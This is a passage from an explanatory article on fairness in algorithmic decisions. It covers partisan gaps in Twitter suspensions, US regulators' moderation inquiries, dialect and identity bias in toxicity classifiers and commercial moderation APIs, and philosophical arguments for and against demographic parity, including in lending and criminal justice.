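| Per 1,000 users in each group | Trump group: rule-breakers | Trump group: suspended | Biden group: rule-breakers | Biden group: suspended |
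|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal treatment | 392 | 196 (50%) | 90 | 45 (50%) |
| Bias against the Trump group | 280 | 196 (70%) | 150 | 45 (30%) |
| Bias against the Biden group | 490 | 196 (40%) | 75 | 45 (60%) |

The Trump group breaks the rules more often in every row. To distinguish between the rows, a researcher would need to compare people who broke the same rule in the same way, much as the Michigan study compared children at equal risk to look for unwarranted disparity.

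Counting links is a poor substitute for this, because linking to a distrusted site is not in itself a violation and the linked article may be accurate. Twitter also had other reasons to suspend people. The team estimated that users in the Trump group were more likely to be bots. *How does Twitter account moderation work?* summarises an earlier study of the 2020 election, which found that suspended users swore more and used more derogatory language. And during the nine months that Mosleh and colleagues studied, after the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021, Twitter removed 70,000 accounts connected with QAnon, a conspiracy movement whose accounts disproportionately shared right-wing content. David Broniatowski mentions this purge in his reply to Jackson (2025), in *Scientists Respond to FTC Inquiry into Tech Censorship*, a collection of 14 responses from researchers.

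These reasons could explain why the actual gap was larger than the simulated one. They could also conceal bias, if moderators judged the same insult differently depending on who wrote it, or if software misread a group's dialect.

The press release overstates the case when it says that people should not attribute the gap to partisan bias. The data support only its later statement that the analyses "do not rule out the possibility of any bias".

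### Disagreement over what counts as misinformation

Some critics object to how studies determine what is false. Joshua Tucker and Zeve Sanderson, who run a research centre on social media and politics at New York University, explain in their reply to Jackson why many conservatives remain unconvinced. If fact-checkers or researchers are biased when they decide what is false, a study that relies on their decisions will find no bias in moderation, even if the platform makes the same mistakes. Spence Purnell of the R Street Institute, a think tank, cites a survey in which 90% of misinformation experts leaned left.

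The Republican-only ratings are strong evidence against the claim that liberal experts produced the result. Tucker and Sanderson also think Community Notes may be more convincing to sceptics. But neither shows which falsehoods a platform should act on. A company that makes rules about vaccines or election fraud will affect different people from one that makes rules about nuclear power or police shootings, even if both apply their rules consistently.

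Broniatowski and his co-authors found, for example, that Facebook's vaccine policy led it to remove vaccine-sceptical accounts at 2.13 times the rate of pro-vaccine accounts. The written policy did not mention politics, but vaccine-sceptical content was more likely to be right-leaning. Facebook also seems to have removed some pro-vaccine content, which Broniatowski considers a sign of flawed enforcement rather than political bias. Someone who thinks Facebook should not have policed claims about vaccines could accept these findings and still call the policy unfair.

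### What equal suspension rates would have required

Twitter suspended about 1,085 of the 9,000 users. To suspend the same number at equal rates, it would have had to suspend about 340 fewer people in the Trump group and about 340 more in the Biden group. If it had applied the Biden group's rate of 4.5% to both groups, it would have suspended about 680 fewer people in the Trump group.

Whether those changes would have been unjust depends on how many people broke the rules. In the equal-treatment row of the table, the Biden group has 90 rule-breakers per 1,000 users. An equal rate of about 12% would mean suspending 120 of every 1,000 users in that group, at least 30 of whom would not have broken the rules. In the Trump group, 272 rule-breakers per 1,000 users would keep their accounts.

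Suppose that, under the simulated rule, a typical user in the Trump group shares 40 low-quality links and a typical user in the Biden group shares 10. For both to have a 33% chance of suspension, each link would have to carry a 1% chance for the Trump-group user and a 3.9% chance for the Biden-group user. The platform would be punishing the same link almost four times as heavily because of the poster's politics. It would also have to estimate every user's politics, and the Community Notes ratio varied between 1.7 and 2.3 depending on how researchers did that.

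Mosleh and colleagues defend unequal rates in legal terms. They distinguish disparate treatment, where people are treated differently because of their group, from disparate impact, where a neutral rule affects one group more. Political orientation is not a protected class in the United States. Disparate impact can amount to discrimination in some settings, such as hiring, but they argue that reducing misinformation and bots is a legitimate goal that justifies it here. That defence applies only to the part of the gap that came from misinformation and bots.

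### How US officials have treated unequal enforcement since 2025

On his first day back in office, in January 2025, Trump signed an order targeting fact-checking on social media. In February the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, opened an inquiry into whether platforms restrict users because of "the content of their speech or affiliations". It asked the public to send complaints.

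In August 2025, FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson wrote to Google's parent company, Alphabet, about news reports that Gmail's spam filters routinely blocked messages from Republicans but not similar messages from Democrats. He warned that such filtering might be an unfair or deceptive practice. According to Krebs on Security (2025), the news story he cited drew on a memo from Targeted Victory, a firm that works for Republican politicians. Axios' *Scoop* (2025) reports that the letter did not announce a new investigation and that Google denies any political bias in its filters. A federal judge and the Federal Election Commission had rejected similar earlier complaints, according to a news report quoted in Slashdot's *FTC Claims Gmail Filtering Republican Emails Threatens 'American Freedoms'*.

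The Gmail letter alleged both unequal rates and that Google treated similar messages differently. The second claim depends on how similar the messages were, for instance in how often recipients marked them as spam.

Ferguson's letter to Apple in February 2026 relied on a count by the Media Research Center, a conservative watchdog, of 620 top stories in the Apple News app in January. According to Fox News, 440 came from outlets rated as left-leaning, 180 from centrist outlets and none from right-leaning ones. Ferguson wrote that the FTC is not the "speech police" but can protect consumers from misleading statements and omissions, Fortune (2026) reports. Senator Marsha Blackburn's office repeated his concerns in a letter.

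A count of the stories Apple selected does not show which stories it could have chosen or how good they were. But quality is a less plausible explanation for a count of zero than it would be for a fourfold difference, because the balanced panel in the Twitter study rated two conservative papers relatively highly.

By August 2026 the FTC was considering a lawsuit against YouTube, as MediaPost's *FTC Mulls Crackdown On YouTube Content Moderation* (2026) reports. Сизов (2026), citing anonymous sources in *Федеральна торгова комісія США розслідує діяльність YouTube через політику соціальних мереж*, writes that investigators were examining whether YouTube broke its own rules when it suspended accounts or demoted content, and so misled people who had signed up expecting to be allowed to post it. The agency had not accused the company of wrongdoing and might still take no action. Ferguson said in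 August that companies may choose their rules but must then follow them.

Applying published rules consistently is a different standard from suspending both sides at equal rates. A platform could meet it while suspending one side 4.4 times as often as the other, but would fail it by breaking its own rules, even if it did so equally often against both sides. Checking this requires the reasons for individual decisions, which European Union law already obliges platforms to give users. In her reply to Jackson, Anna Lenhart, a policy fellow at George Washington University, describes a public database that collects these reasons. The database leaves out the posts and accounts concerned, so researchers who want to compare similar cases have to apply to the platforms for more data.

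## Toxicity classifiers and equal flagging rates

Studies of account suspensions group people by their politics. But much moderation starts with software that scores individual posts for "toxicity" (language hostile enough to drive people out of a discussion) and flags those above a cut-off. Researchers who study the fairness of these classifiers use "group" to mean the people who write posts, the people mentioned in them or the people attacked in them, and equal flagging rates mean something different in each case.

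### Writers, people mentioned and people attacked

If a platform compares posts by gay and straight users, equal rates mean that the same share of each group's posts is removed. That is a sensible target if both groups break the rules equally often, but the political groups on Twitter did not.

Suppose the platform compares posts that mention gay people with posts that mention straight people. Both categories include personal stories, news and insults, but 20% of the posts mentioning gay people are abusive, compared with 5% of those mentioning straight people. Equal flagging rates would leave some abuse of gay people online, remove harmless posts about straight people, or both.

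All posts that attack a group break the rules, so the base rate of violations is 100% whichever group they attack. A perfect classifier flags them all, and equal flagging rates mean equal false negative rates. Parity doesn't conflict with accuracy here, as long as the platform compares rates and not numbers of flagged posts.

The targets of hateful tweets differ widely by country and language. For *HateDay*, Tonneau, Liu and colleagues (2024) had annotators label random samples of tweets from a single day in September 2022, covering eight languages and four English-speaking countries. Attacks on religious groups, mostly Muslims, made up 41% of hateful tweets in India. The Kenyan sample contained no such attacks, though it had only 31 hateful tweets. Up to 66% of hateful tweets in German attacked people for their politics.

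The totals also depend on the definition of hate. *HateDay* counted political attacks as hate and found that 0.7% of tweets were hateful on average. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues, 2026) applied Twitter's policy, which did not protect political groups, to a larger sample from the same day and found 0.29%.

### Rebalancing comments that mention an identity

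An early toxicity classifier from Jigsaw, a unit of Google, gave high scores to harmless sentences such as "I am a gay man". *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification* (Dixon, Li and colleagues, 2017) traced the problem to the training data, 127,820 comments from the pages where Wikipedia's editors discuss articles. The word "gay" appeared in 3% of the toxic comments but only 0.5% of all comments.

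About 9.6% of the comments in a test sample from the same source were toxic. Combining this figure with the word frequencies gives a rough estimate of how often comments containing each word were toxic.

| Word | Share of toxic comments containing it | Share of all comments containing it | Estimated share of comments with the word that were toxic |
|---|---|---|---|
| gay | 3% | 0.5% | 58% |
| homosexual | 0.8% | 0.2% | 38% |
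| muslim | 0.2% | 0.1% | 19% |
| black | 0.7% | 0.6% | 11% |
| heterosexual | 0.02% | 0.03% | 6% |

Dixon and colleagues added harmless sentences containing the most affected words until comments with those words were toxic no more often than other comments. They took these sentences from Wikipedia articles and assumed they were harmless. Of 1,000 that were checked, 99.5% were harmless. They balanced short and long comments separately, because toxic comments tend to be short and the classifier was sensitive to length.

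The whole repair took 4,620 additions. The table's figures imply that about 370 of the 640 comments containing "gay" were toxic, so the repair would have needed about 3,200 additions for that word alone.

To test the result, the team inserted 51 identity terms into template sentences, half toxic and half harmless. They calculated the false positive rate for each term and added up the differences from the overall rate. The total fell 29%, from 74.13 to 52.94. Adding the same number of random Wikipedia texts did not help, so the improvement did not come from extra data alone. The differences in false negative rates also shrank. On ordinary comments, the classifier still ranked a toxic comment above a harmless one about 96% of the time.

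The repair has the same aim as Kamiran and Calders' reweighting. It was reasonable here because mentioning gay people does not make a sentence toxic, and when a comment is insulting, the insult is usually in the text the classifier receives. In diabetes screening, by contrast, race carried information about risk that the other inputs lacked.

The rebalanced data does not represent real comments, because the added sentences came from an encyclopedia. About 58% of the 640 original comments with "gay" were toxic. A moderator who flagged only 9.6% of them, the overall rate, would flag about 60 and leave at least 300 toxic comments online, and these are the comments most likely to hurt gay readers.

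Dixon and colleagues also distinguish bias in a model from unfairness in its use. Suppose a classifier scores comments too high when they contain the word "gay". If a website removes every comment with a high score, this error suppresses discussion of gay life. If moderators read all comments before publication and start with the highest scores, the same error gets those comments published sooner.

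### Dialect and biased labels

Adding harmless examples corrects a misleading association but not wrong labels. In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) found evidence of wrong labels on text in African American English, a dialect many African Americans use. Some of its everyday expressions contain words that outsiders find offensive. Perspective, Jigsaw's public scoring service, scored "I saw him yesterday" 6% for toxicity and a version with the word "ass" 95%, although speakers of the dialect understand both as harmless.

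Sap and colleagues studied two widely used collections of tweets that paid online workers had labelled. Twitter does not record race, so the researchers estimated each tweet's dialect from its vocabulary. In both collections, the workers were more likely to label a tweet "offensive" or "abusive" if it resembled African American English.

Classifiers trained on these labels showed the same disparity. One marked 46.3% of inoffensive tweets in African American English as offensive, compared with 9.0% of those in white-aligned English. The other marked 26.0% and 4.5% of inoffensive tweets, respectively, as abusive.

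The 46.3% figure would not apply to ordinary tweets, because the collection started from a list of hate speech terms and 77% of its tweets were labelled "offensive". But the comparison may understate the bias within the collection, because if a worker wrongly labelled a harmless tweet offensive and the classifier agreed, the flag counted as correct.

The team also ran the first classifier on 56 million tweets without toxicity labels. On average, it assigned the label "offensive" a probability of 38.7% for tweets in African American English and 18.5% for tweets in white-aligned English. Among users who had reported their race in a survey, the figures were 20.0% for African American and 13.5% for white users. This gap is smaller, probably because many African Americans tweet in the dialect only sometimes or not at all.

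Without labels, Sap and colleagues could compare only selection rates. To interpret the gap as bias, they assumed that the average tweet is equally toxic across dialects. They acknowledge that checking this would require a deep understanding of social norms around profanity.

Their experiment with annotators is better evidence because it kept the tweets the same. Workers rated 1,351 tweets under one of three conditions. When they saw only the text, 42.5% of their answers about tweets in African American English were that the tweet could offend someone. That share was 33.1% when workers also saw the tweet's likely dialect, and 30.1% when they were prompted to consider the writer's likely race.

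The experiment shows that the label depends on what annotators know about the writer. It cannot show which label is right, and annotators may have become more lenient to avoid seeming prejudiced. The case for the lower figures depends on how speakers of the dialect understand these words, and three quarters of the annotators were white.

Annotators' attitudes also affect their labels. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) describes a 2022 study, also led by Sap, in which people who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs were more likely to rate African American English as toxic and less likely to rate anti-Black language as toxic. A classifier trained on their labels would wrongly flag more posts in African American English and miss more abuse of Black people.

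Later studies tried to separate dialect from content. In *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets* (2019), Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber trained classifiers on five collections of tweets and found racial disparities with all of them. When they compared only tweets containing the same keyword, the gap for a harassment classifier narrowed substantially but did not close. Among tweets containing one reclaimed racial slur, another classifier marked white-aligned tweets as hate speech more often. This reverses the overall pattern and may be right, since the word is more likely to be hostile when an outsider uses it.

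*A Comprehensive View of the Biases of Toxicity and Sentiment Analysis Methods* (Resende, 2024) tested six scoring methods on Twitter, YouTube and interview data. Most methods still showed bias against expressions from African American English after adjustment for grammar, vocabulary and meaning.

The problem persists in newer tools. Ghimire (2025), in *How AI Fails*, found that a widely used open toxicity model gave text in African American English toxicity scores 1.8 times as high on average as text in standard American English, and "identity hate" scores 8.8 times as high. Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025), in *Rejected Dialects*, found a related bias in reward models, which score a chatbot's possible answers during training. Given the same text in two dialects, the models often scored the mainstream version higher, so differences in subject matter cannot explain the bias.

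In most of the evidence about tweets, researchers infer dialect from words. *Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection* (2021), for example, uses the same dialect model as Sap and colleagues. If that model misclassifies profanity as dialect, a study that relies on it will overstate the gap. The survey of users who reported their own race avoids this problem, and the gap there was smaller but still present.

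### An audit of flagging rates

Achara and Chhabra (2025), in *Watching the AI Watchdogs*, applied demographic parity to four commercial moderation services: OpenAI's Moderation API, Perspective, Google Cloud Natural Language and Clarifai. Most of their data came from a public collection of comments described in *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text* (Borkan, 2019). Paid workers had marked the identities each comment in that collection refers to. The audit used comments about a single gender, ethnicity, disability or sexual orientation, along with 1,147 comments from left-wing and right-wing Reddit forums.

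Achara and Chhabra ask whether services wrongly flag content from users in minority groups. Except in the Reddit data, however, comments are grouped by whom they mention, so a hostile comment about gay people counts as "minority" content, whoever wrote it.

For each characteristic, the audit compared comments about the largest or "majority" group, such as heterosexual people, with comments about all the other groups combined. OpenAI's service had the largest gaps in selection rates overall, at 13.2 percentage points for sexual orientation, 7.4 for gender, 5.1 for ethnicity and 3.3 for disability. Google's gaps were close to zero. Every service had its largest gap for sexual orientation.

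The measure is an absolute difference, so it gives the size of a gap but not its direction. Even with a direction, a 13-point gap would be hard to interpret without the base rates. In Dixon and colleagues' Wikipedia data, about 58% of comments with "gay" were toxic, compared with about 6% of comments with "heterosexual". A perfect classifier would have shown a gap of about 52 points on that data, and a 13-point gap would have been a sign that a classifier was missing abuse. The proportions may be quite different in the audit's data. The collection includes toxicity labels, so the audit could have compared base rates as well.

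Achara and Chhabra partly account for differences in content by using conditional statistical parity, another name for conditional demographic parity. They used a separate language model to classify each comment's "regard", meaning whether it is positive or negative about the group it mentions, and then compared selection rates among negative comments only. OpenAI's gaps were again the largest, and Google's were again very small.

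This comparison is fairer, but "negative" covers everything from mild criticism to threats, and 67.3% of the comments fell into that category. One group's negative comments could still be much more violent than another's. The regard model might also be biased. If it misclassified harmless comments about gay people as negative, that category would contain more harmless comments about them. A moderation service that flagged comments too readily when they contained the word "gay" might then appear to treat both groups equally.

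The results also depend on the cut-off. Achara and Chhabra flagged any comment that scored at least 0.5, although Perspective's developers recommend 0.7 or higher. At 0.7, Perspective came closer to parity and Google moved further from it.

The audit's baseline was a classifier that flags comments by tossing a coin, which the researchers call "Always Fair". It satisfies parity for the same reason as the hospital's lottery. Google's service came closest to this baseline, and it also flagged the largest share of comments. It scores comments on 16 sensitive topics, some of which have little to do with safety, and the researchers counted a high score on any of them as a flag. If a service flags nearly every comment, its flagging rates can't differ much between groups.

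### Error rates and identity swaps

In *Lost in Moderation*, Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025) examined three of the same services, along with Amazon's and Microsoft's. They measured errors against human labels in four collections of text, each with equal numbers of hateful and harmless examples for every group. On the collection that both audits used, the three shared services performed as follows.

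| Service | Size of gaps in the parity audit | False positive rate | False negative rate | Share of all comments misclassified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Smallest | 58.4% | 1.8% | 30% |
| OpenAI | Largest | 17.1% | 25.6% | 21% |
| Perspective | In between | 3.3% | 20.9% | 12% |

Google's service came closest to parity but had the highest false positive rate on all four collections. In one collection, it flagged 385 of the 400 texts about Jewish people, although only 200 of the 400 were hateful.

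All five services missed much of the hate that avoids slurs and explicit language. On a partly machine-written collection of such texts, false negative rates ranged from 33% for OpenAI to 75% for Perspective. The services often missed hateful texts about disabled people. They also wrongly flagged replies that condemned hate, slurs reclaimed by the people they once insulted, and harmless texts about Black, Jewish, Muslim and LGBTQIA+ people.

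Hartmann and colleagues acknowledge that error rates can be misleading because the human labels may be wrong, as they were for dialect, or because one group's texts may be harder to judge. They therefore added a test that changes only the identity in a sentence. *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness* (Garg, Limtiaco and colleagues, 2019) illustrates the idea with a classifier that rated "Some people are gay" as toxic and "Some people are straight" as harmless. The sentences differ only in the identity mentioned, so neither base rates nor biased labels in the test data can explain the different ratings.

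Hartmann and colleagues made 34 such substitutions in about 25,700 pairs of template sentences and 9,200 pairs based on real posts. Most minority terms raised the hate score, though often only slightly. Terms for LGBTQIA+ people raised it most consistently, in every sample and with every service. Terms for Latino people usually lowered it compared with "white". OpenAI's service, which had the largest gaps in the parity audit, appeared the least biased in this test.

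The two findings are compatible. OpenAI's service could give little weight to identity words and still flag comments about some groups more often because those comments are more hostile.

A swap test requires both versions of a sentence to mean the same thing apart from the identity. "Gay pride" and "straight pride" fail this requirement because the first names a civil rights movement and the second is usually used to mock it. Hartmann and colleagues reduced this problem by using neutral terms and mostly short, explicit sentences. The test also covers only the people mentioned, so it doesn't measure how a service treats a writer's dialect. A service that gave every sentence a high score would pass, so swap tests are useful only alongside error rates.

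Hate is far rarer on real platforms than in these balanced collections, so a flagging rate there can mostly reflect false flags. Suppose a service with Perspective's error rates in the table scans posts by two groups of writers, and 0.2% of the first group's posts and 0.6% of the second's are hateful. It would flag about 3.5% of the first group's posts and 3.8% of the second's. Hate is three times as common in the second group's posts, but the flagging rates hardly differ because more than 85% of the flags in each group are false.

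When violations are rare and the classifier is imprecise, a large gap in flagging rates between groups of writers is therefore good evidence that their false positive rates differ. This makes demographic parity more informative here than in medicine. The argument is weaker for language that is offensive but not hateful, which *HateDay* found to be 2.5 to 19 times as common as hate speech. It does not apply to datasets made up of comments chosen because they are about particular groups, since more than half of those comments may be toxic.

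A classifier can also treat groups unequally through chance. Gomez, Machado and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Arbitrariness in Content Moderation*, repeatedly trained language models to detect toxicity, changing only the random number that starts the process. The models were about equally accurate overall, but their classifications conflicted on 38% of statements about race, compared with 20% of misogynistic or misandrist statements. Posts about two groups could therefore be flagged at the same rate even if chance had much more influence on which posts were flagged for one group than for the other.

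Some disparities arise before a classifier runs. Moderation software splits text into small units, and the same message takes more units in some languages than in others. *Where Does the Asymmetry Enter?* (2026) points out that a limit on the number of units therefore cuts off more of the message in languages that need more of them. It recommends running the same fairness test at several stages of a moderation system to find where a gap begins.

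### Equal accuracy for targeted groups

In *Fairness-Aware Multi-Group Target Detection in Online Discussion*, Gupta, De-Arteaga and Lease (2026) propose equal accuracy as the standard for an earlier step in moderation, identifying a post's "target". They define this as any group the post is directed at or about, even if the post is harmless. A remark can be harmless about one group and a slur about another, so a classifier may need to identify the target before it can assess toxicity.

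They argue that mistakes at this step are equally bad in both directions. For example, mistaking a post about Latino people for one about Black people is as bad as the reverse. A standard that counts all mistakes alike therefore suits the task better than equalized odds, which controls misses and false alarms separately. Their example has 200 posts and two groups.

| Standard and group | Posts about the group | Missed | Wrongly attributed to the group | Accuracy |
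|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equalized odds, group A | 100 | 20 | 30 | 75% |
| Equalized odds, group B | 20 | 4 | 54 | 71% |
| Equal accuracy, group A | 100 | 23 | 23 | 77% |
| Equal accuracy, group B | 20 | 5 | 41 | 77% |

Under equalized odds, the system wrongly attributes 54 posts to the smaller group. A toxicity classifier trained on these results would learn a distorted picture of how people talk about that group.

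Gupta and colleagues state that equalized odds and equal accuracy can hold together only if base rates are equal or the system guesses at random. The theorem overlooks a case. With t for the share of a group's posts that the system finds and f for its false positive rate, accuracy is pt + (1 − p)(1 − f), where p is the base rate. If t and f are the same for both groups, the difference in accuracy is

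(p₁ − p₂)(t + f − 1).

This is zero whenever the false negative rate, 1 − t, equals the false positive rate. A system with both error rates at 20% in every group is 80% accurate for each group, whatever the base rates. The lower half of the table is close to this case. Both error rates are between 23% and 25% in both groups, so it also nearly satisfies equalized odds.

Plain accuracy is also misleading when few posts are about a group. A system that never recognised posts about group B would still be 90% accurate for that group. In their experiments, Gupta and colleagues avoid this by using balanced accuracy, the average of the share of posts about a group that the system finds and the share of other posts it correctly leaves out. Balanced accuracy does not depend on base rates, and it is equal across groups whenever equalized odds holds, so the conflict in the theorem does not apply to the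 measure they used in training and testing.

The practical results are better than the theory suggests. One collection contained about 22,000 posts about Black people and about 2,000 about Native Americans. Ordinary training gave a balanced accuracy of 87% for posts about Black people and 65% for posts about Native Americans. Adding a penalty for differences between groups changed these to 84% and 79%, and raised the average across seven groups from 77% to 82%. In a second collection, the penalty halved the largest gap between groups and left the average unchanged.

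Most of the narrowing came from better results for the smaller group. In the reweighting simulations, by contrast, a small group with higher prevalence bore most of the burden. Gupta and colleagues did not test whether better recognition of targets leads to better decisions about toxicity. Equal accuracy would also be harder to defend for those decisions, because leaving a threat online and deleting a harmless joke harm different people in different ways.

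## Arguments for equal rates where outcomes differ

Many organisations use demographic parity, but few researchers defend it in print. Moritz Hardt, one of the researchers who proposed equalized odds, wrote in a blog post that any paper adopting demographic parity as a general measure of fairness is "fundamentally flawed", though he accepted that it suits some applications. Foulds and Pan, in *Are Parity-Based Notions of AI Fairness Desirable?*, reply that equality has value in itself. They imagine a parent with one toy and two children, one slightly better behaved than the other. Few parents would give the toy to the better behaved child instead of asking the two to share.

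The example is persuasive because both children would enjoy the toy. A diabetes test is worth little to someone at low risk, so giving equal shares of tests to two groups with different levels of risk does not benefit them equally. A preference for equality is therefore not enough to justify parity where outcomes differ.

### Equal groups and distorted records

Friedler and colleagues, in *On the (im)possibility of fairness* (2016), distinguish the quality that a decision should depend on from the data used to measure it. For example, an employer wants to know how good applicants are at selling but sees only their CVs and interviews. Nobody can observe the quality directly, so any claim that the decision is fair needs an assumption about how well the data reflect it. Friedler and colleagues call such assumptions worldviews and name two. "What you see is what you get" is the assumption that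 the data closely reflect the quality. "We're all equal" is the assumption that the groups do not differ in the quality, so any difference in the data is a distortion.

Binns argues in *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness* (2019) that when people seem to disagree about whether to treat similar individuals alike or groups alike, they often disagree about these worldviews instead.

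Yeom and Tschantz (2018), in *Avoiding Disparity Amplification under Different Worldviews*, worked out which fairness criterion each worldview supports. Write Y′ for the quality that matters and Y for the recorded outcome. A system amplifies disparity if the gap in its selection rates is larger than the gap in Y′:

|P(Ŷ = 1 | A = a) − P(Ŷ = 1 | A = b)| > |P(Y′ = 1 | A = a) − P(Y′ = 1 | A = b)|.

In this analysis, a worldview supports a criterion if every system that meets the criterion avoids amplification and a perfect predictor of Y′ meets it too. When the groups are equal, the gap in base rates is zero, so a system avoids amplification only if it satisfies demographic parity. When the records are accurate, equalized odds passes both tests, because it keeps the gap in selection rates within the gap in base rates and a perfect predictor makes no errors. But if the records are biased, a system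 can satisfy equalized odds and still amplify disparity.

Binns paired accurate records with calibration, but Yeom and Tschantz reject calibration as a safeguard because a cut-off can turn a tiny difference in calibrated scores into a huge difference in decisions. If everyone in one group scores 50% and nearly everyone in another scores 51%, a cut-off between the two selects almost all of the second group and none of the first.

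The argument from equal groups may rest on a false premise, since the groups may really differ. The records can't show whether they do, because the argument assumes that the records are distorted. Yeom and Tschantz's own example of a bad use of parity is requiring it between men and women in a model that predicts physical strength. They also prove that parity limits accuracy when groups differ, and their limit is equivalent to Zhao and Gordon's bound.

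Yeom and Tschantz doubt that either worldview is ever exactly right, so they also define a compromise in which a fraction α of the recorded gap is real. The selection rates may differ by at most α times the recorded gap. If the hospital thinks 40% of its 10-point gap is real, it may flag 17% of the first group and 13% of the second. Setting α to 0 gives demographic parity. Setting α too low reduces accuracy. If the files were accurate, using 0.4 would limit average accuracy across the two groups to 97%. The system can amplify disparity if α is too high.

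A weakness of this compromise is that α compares the sizes of two gaps but ignores their direction. In the invented example of postpartum depression, the recorded rates were 6% and 9%, but the true rates were 15% and 12%. Both gaps are 3 points, so α is 1, and a model could pass the test by flagging 6% of the first group and 9% of the second, although the first group has more depression. A hospital using the test therefore has to know which group has the higher true rate.

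### Differences caused by injustice

A second argument is that decisions should not pass on the effects of injustice, even if the records are accurate and the groups differ. Hertweck, Heitz and Loi (2020), in *On the Moral Justification of Statistical Parity*, examine when this argument would justify equal rates. They use the term "life's bias" for influences, such as schools, parents' income and stereotypes, that can turn equal potential at birth into unequal ability.

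One argument starts from an example in Binns in which women have repaid loans less often than men. Lenders may have given men more time to pay, in which case the records understate how reliable women are. Or women may actually find repayment harder because they are more often single parents. An individual woman controls neither the lenders' leniency nor the social arrangements that leave more women raising children alone. According to the argument, if it is unfair to put her at a disadvantage because of the first, it is also unfair to do so because of the second.

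By this reasoning, organisations should require parity exactly when the groups have equal potential and either the records are biased or the difference in ability is unjust. People who accept this rule can still disagree about what is unjust. Luck egalitarians, who think people should not be worse off through bad luck, accept only inequalities that result from people's own choices. The philosopher John Rawls accepted some inequalities that come from talent, provided that social class does not influence them and the worst-off benefit as much as possible. Hertweck and colleagues also mention the view that parents do nothing unjust by reading bedtime stories to their children, even if this gives the children an advantage and is more common in some cultures.

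Hertweck and colleagues conclude that the rule does not always hold. Equal selection is not always the right response when a group has equal potential and suffers an injustice, and it can be right when these conditions are not met.

The first part of the rule fails for medical tests. In the earlier example of housing beside a smelter, the groups were equal at birth and the difference in lung disease is unjust, so the rule requires the test to select both groups for treatment at equal rates. This would deny care to some of the people the city harmed. Hertweck and colleagues discuss a similar case without injustice, in which an inherited disease is common in a population descended from a few founders. They suggest that spending more on detecting and treating the disease in that population could be just, because its members are not responsible for their higher risk.

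The argument for equal rates is stronger when people can benefit from selection whatever their current score. Suppose one group of applicants had less money and took paid odd jobs while the other group did unpaid internships. If the poorer applicants could learn the work quickly, equal hiring rates would give them an opportunity they had missed. Foulds and Pan cite President Lyndon Johnson's 1965 comparison to a race in which one runner wears shackles. That runner is 40 yards behind when the judges stop the race, and removing the shackles does not make the rest of the race fair.

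The best objection in such cases is that the applicants who lose a job because of the correction may not have caused the injustice, and some may have suffered a smaller one themselves. Foulds and Pan cite the complaint that a runner who started ten or twenty yards behind also deserves help. Parity between two broad groups does not help a poor applicant in the richer group.

Loans are a less certain benefit, because a borrower who cannot repay may end up worse off. Ramnarayan (2018), in *Equalizing Financial Impact in Supervised Learning*, thinks parity may be closer to fair where past mistreatment explains a gap in base rates, but he warns against enforcing it blindly. He proposes that lenders consider how much a wrongful refusal harms each applicant. If it harms a poor applicant twice as much as a rich one, the lender should refuse qualified poor applicants at half the rate of qualified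 rich ones, which directs the help to people who can repay.

When being selected is a burden, equal rates can keep a group from being penalized twice for the same injustice. If poor schooling makes mistakes on benefit forms more common in one group, investigating that group more often puts its members under suspicion as well. But a city that equalizes investigation rates has to leave more mistakes uncorrected in that group, investigate more people in the other group who made no mistakes, or both. Simplifying the form would reduce mistakes without either drawback.

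### Acting without reliable outcome data

A city or hospital can compare selection rates across groups without knowing anyone's true outcome. Makhlouf and colleagues therefore consider demographic parity suitable when flawed or biased measurement makes the recorded outcome unreliable.

Foulds and Pan describe an extreme case, a program that the medical school of St George's Hospital in London developed in the late 1970s and early 1980s to screen applicants. Its developers adjusted it until its scores had a correlation of more than 90% with the selection panel's. The panel had favoured white men, so the program reduced the chance of an interview for women and ethnic minorities. An audit that treated the panel's decisions as correct would have found few errors. But comparing interview rates would have given the school a reason to look at how the panel made its decisions.

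This is a good argument for measuring selection rates, but a weaker one for equalizing them. If the outcome data are unreliable, the hospital does not know the true base rates, so it has no more evidence that they are equal than that they differ. In the health software that Obermeyer and colleagues studied, equal selection rates would have worsened a bias against Black patients.

Foulds and Pan argue that an organisation should nevertheless lean towards equal rates when it is unsure. If it wrongly removes a fair difference, the advantaged group bears the cost. If it wrongly keeps an unfair one, the disadvantaged group does, and that group usually has fewer resources to cope. Let q be the chance that the difference is unfair, D the harm of keeping an unfair difference and F the harm of removing a fair one. Equalizing does less expected harm when

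q × D > (1 − q) × F.

If D is twice F, a chance of more than one in three is enough.

The argument depends on any harm from a mistaken correction falling on the advantaged group. This is plausible when a disadvantaged group receives too few job interviews or too many fraud investigations. In diabetes screening, by contrast, equal rates would harm the group with more disease by denying some Asian Americans useful tests.

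Foulds and Pan would not use parity where there is evidence of a legitimate difference, and they generally recommend keeping accuracy within about 5% of the original model's. The accuracy limit offers little protection if it applies only to overall accuracy. In Ionescu and colleagues' simulations, overall accuracy hardly changed even when a small group's missed cases rose sharply. A hospital would need a separate limit on missed cases in each group.

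### The cost of parity in criminal justice

Critics usually judge parity by how much accuracy is lost. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai (2026), in *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice*, argue that this overstates the loss when the records used to measure accuracy are biased. Judges want to know whether a defendant will commit a crime, especially a violent one, but the data show only whether police arrested the person again. According to research cited in the paper, Black and white Americans are equally likely to use marijuana illegally, but police arrest Black people for possession about twice as often. If a fairer model's predictions disagree with the arrest records, some of the predictions counted as errors may be correct.

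Cofone and Khern-am-nuai also dispute that a standard model is a neutral baseline. In 60,789 records from COMPAS, the risk assessment tool, Black people were 2.07 times as likely as others to have a high-risk rating. A standard model trained on these records increased the ratio to 2.66. A cut-off can cause such an increase when a model has little information. If the only information is that 60% of one group and 40% of another have high ratings, a cut-off of 50% will give a high rating to everyone in the first group and no one in the second.

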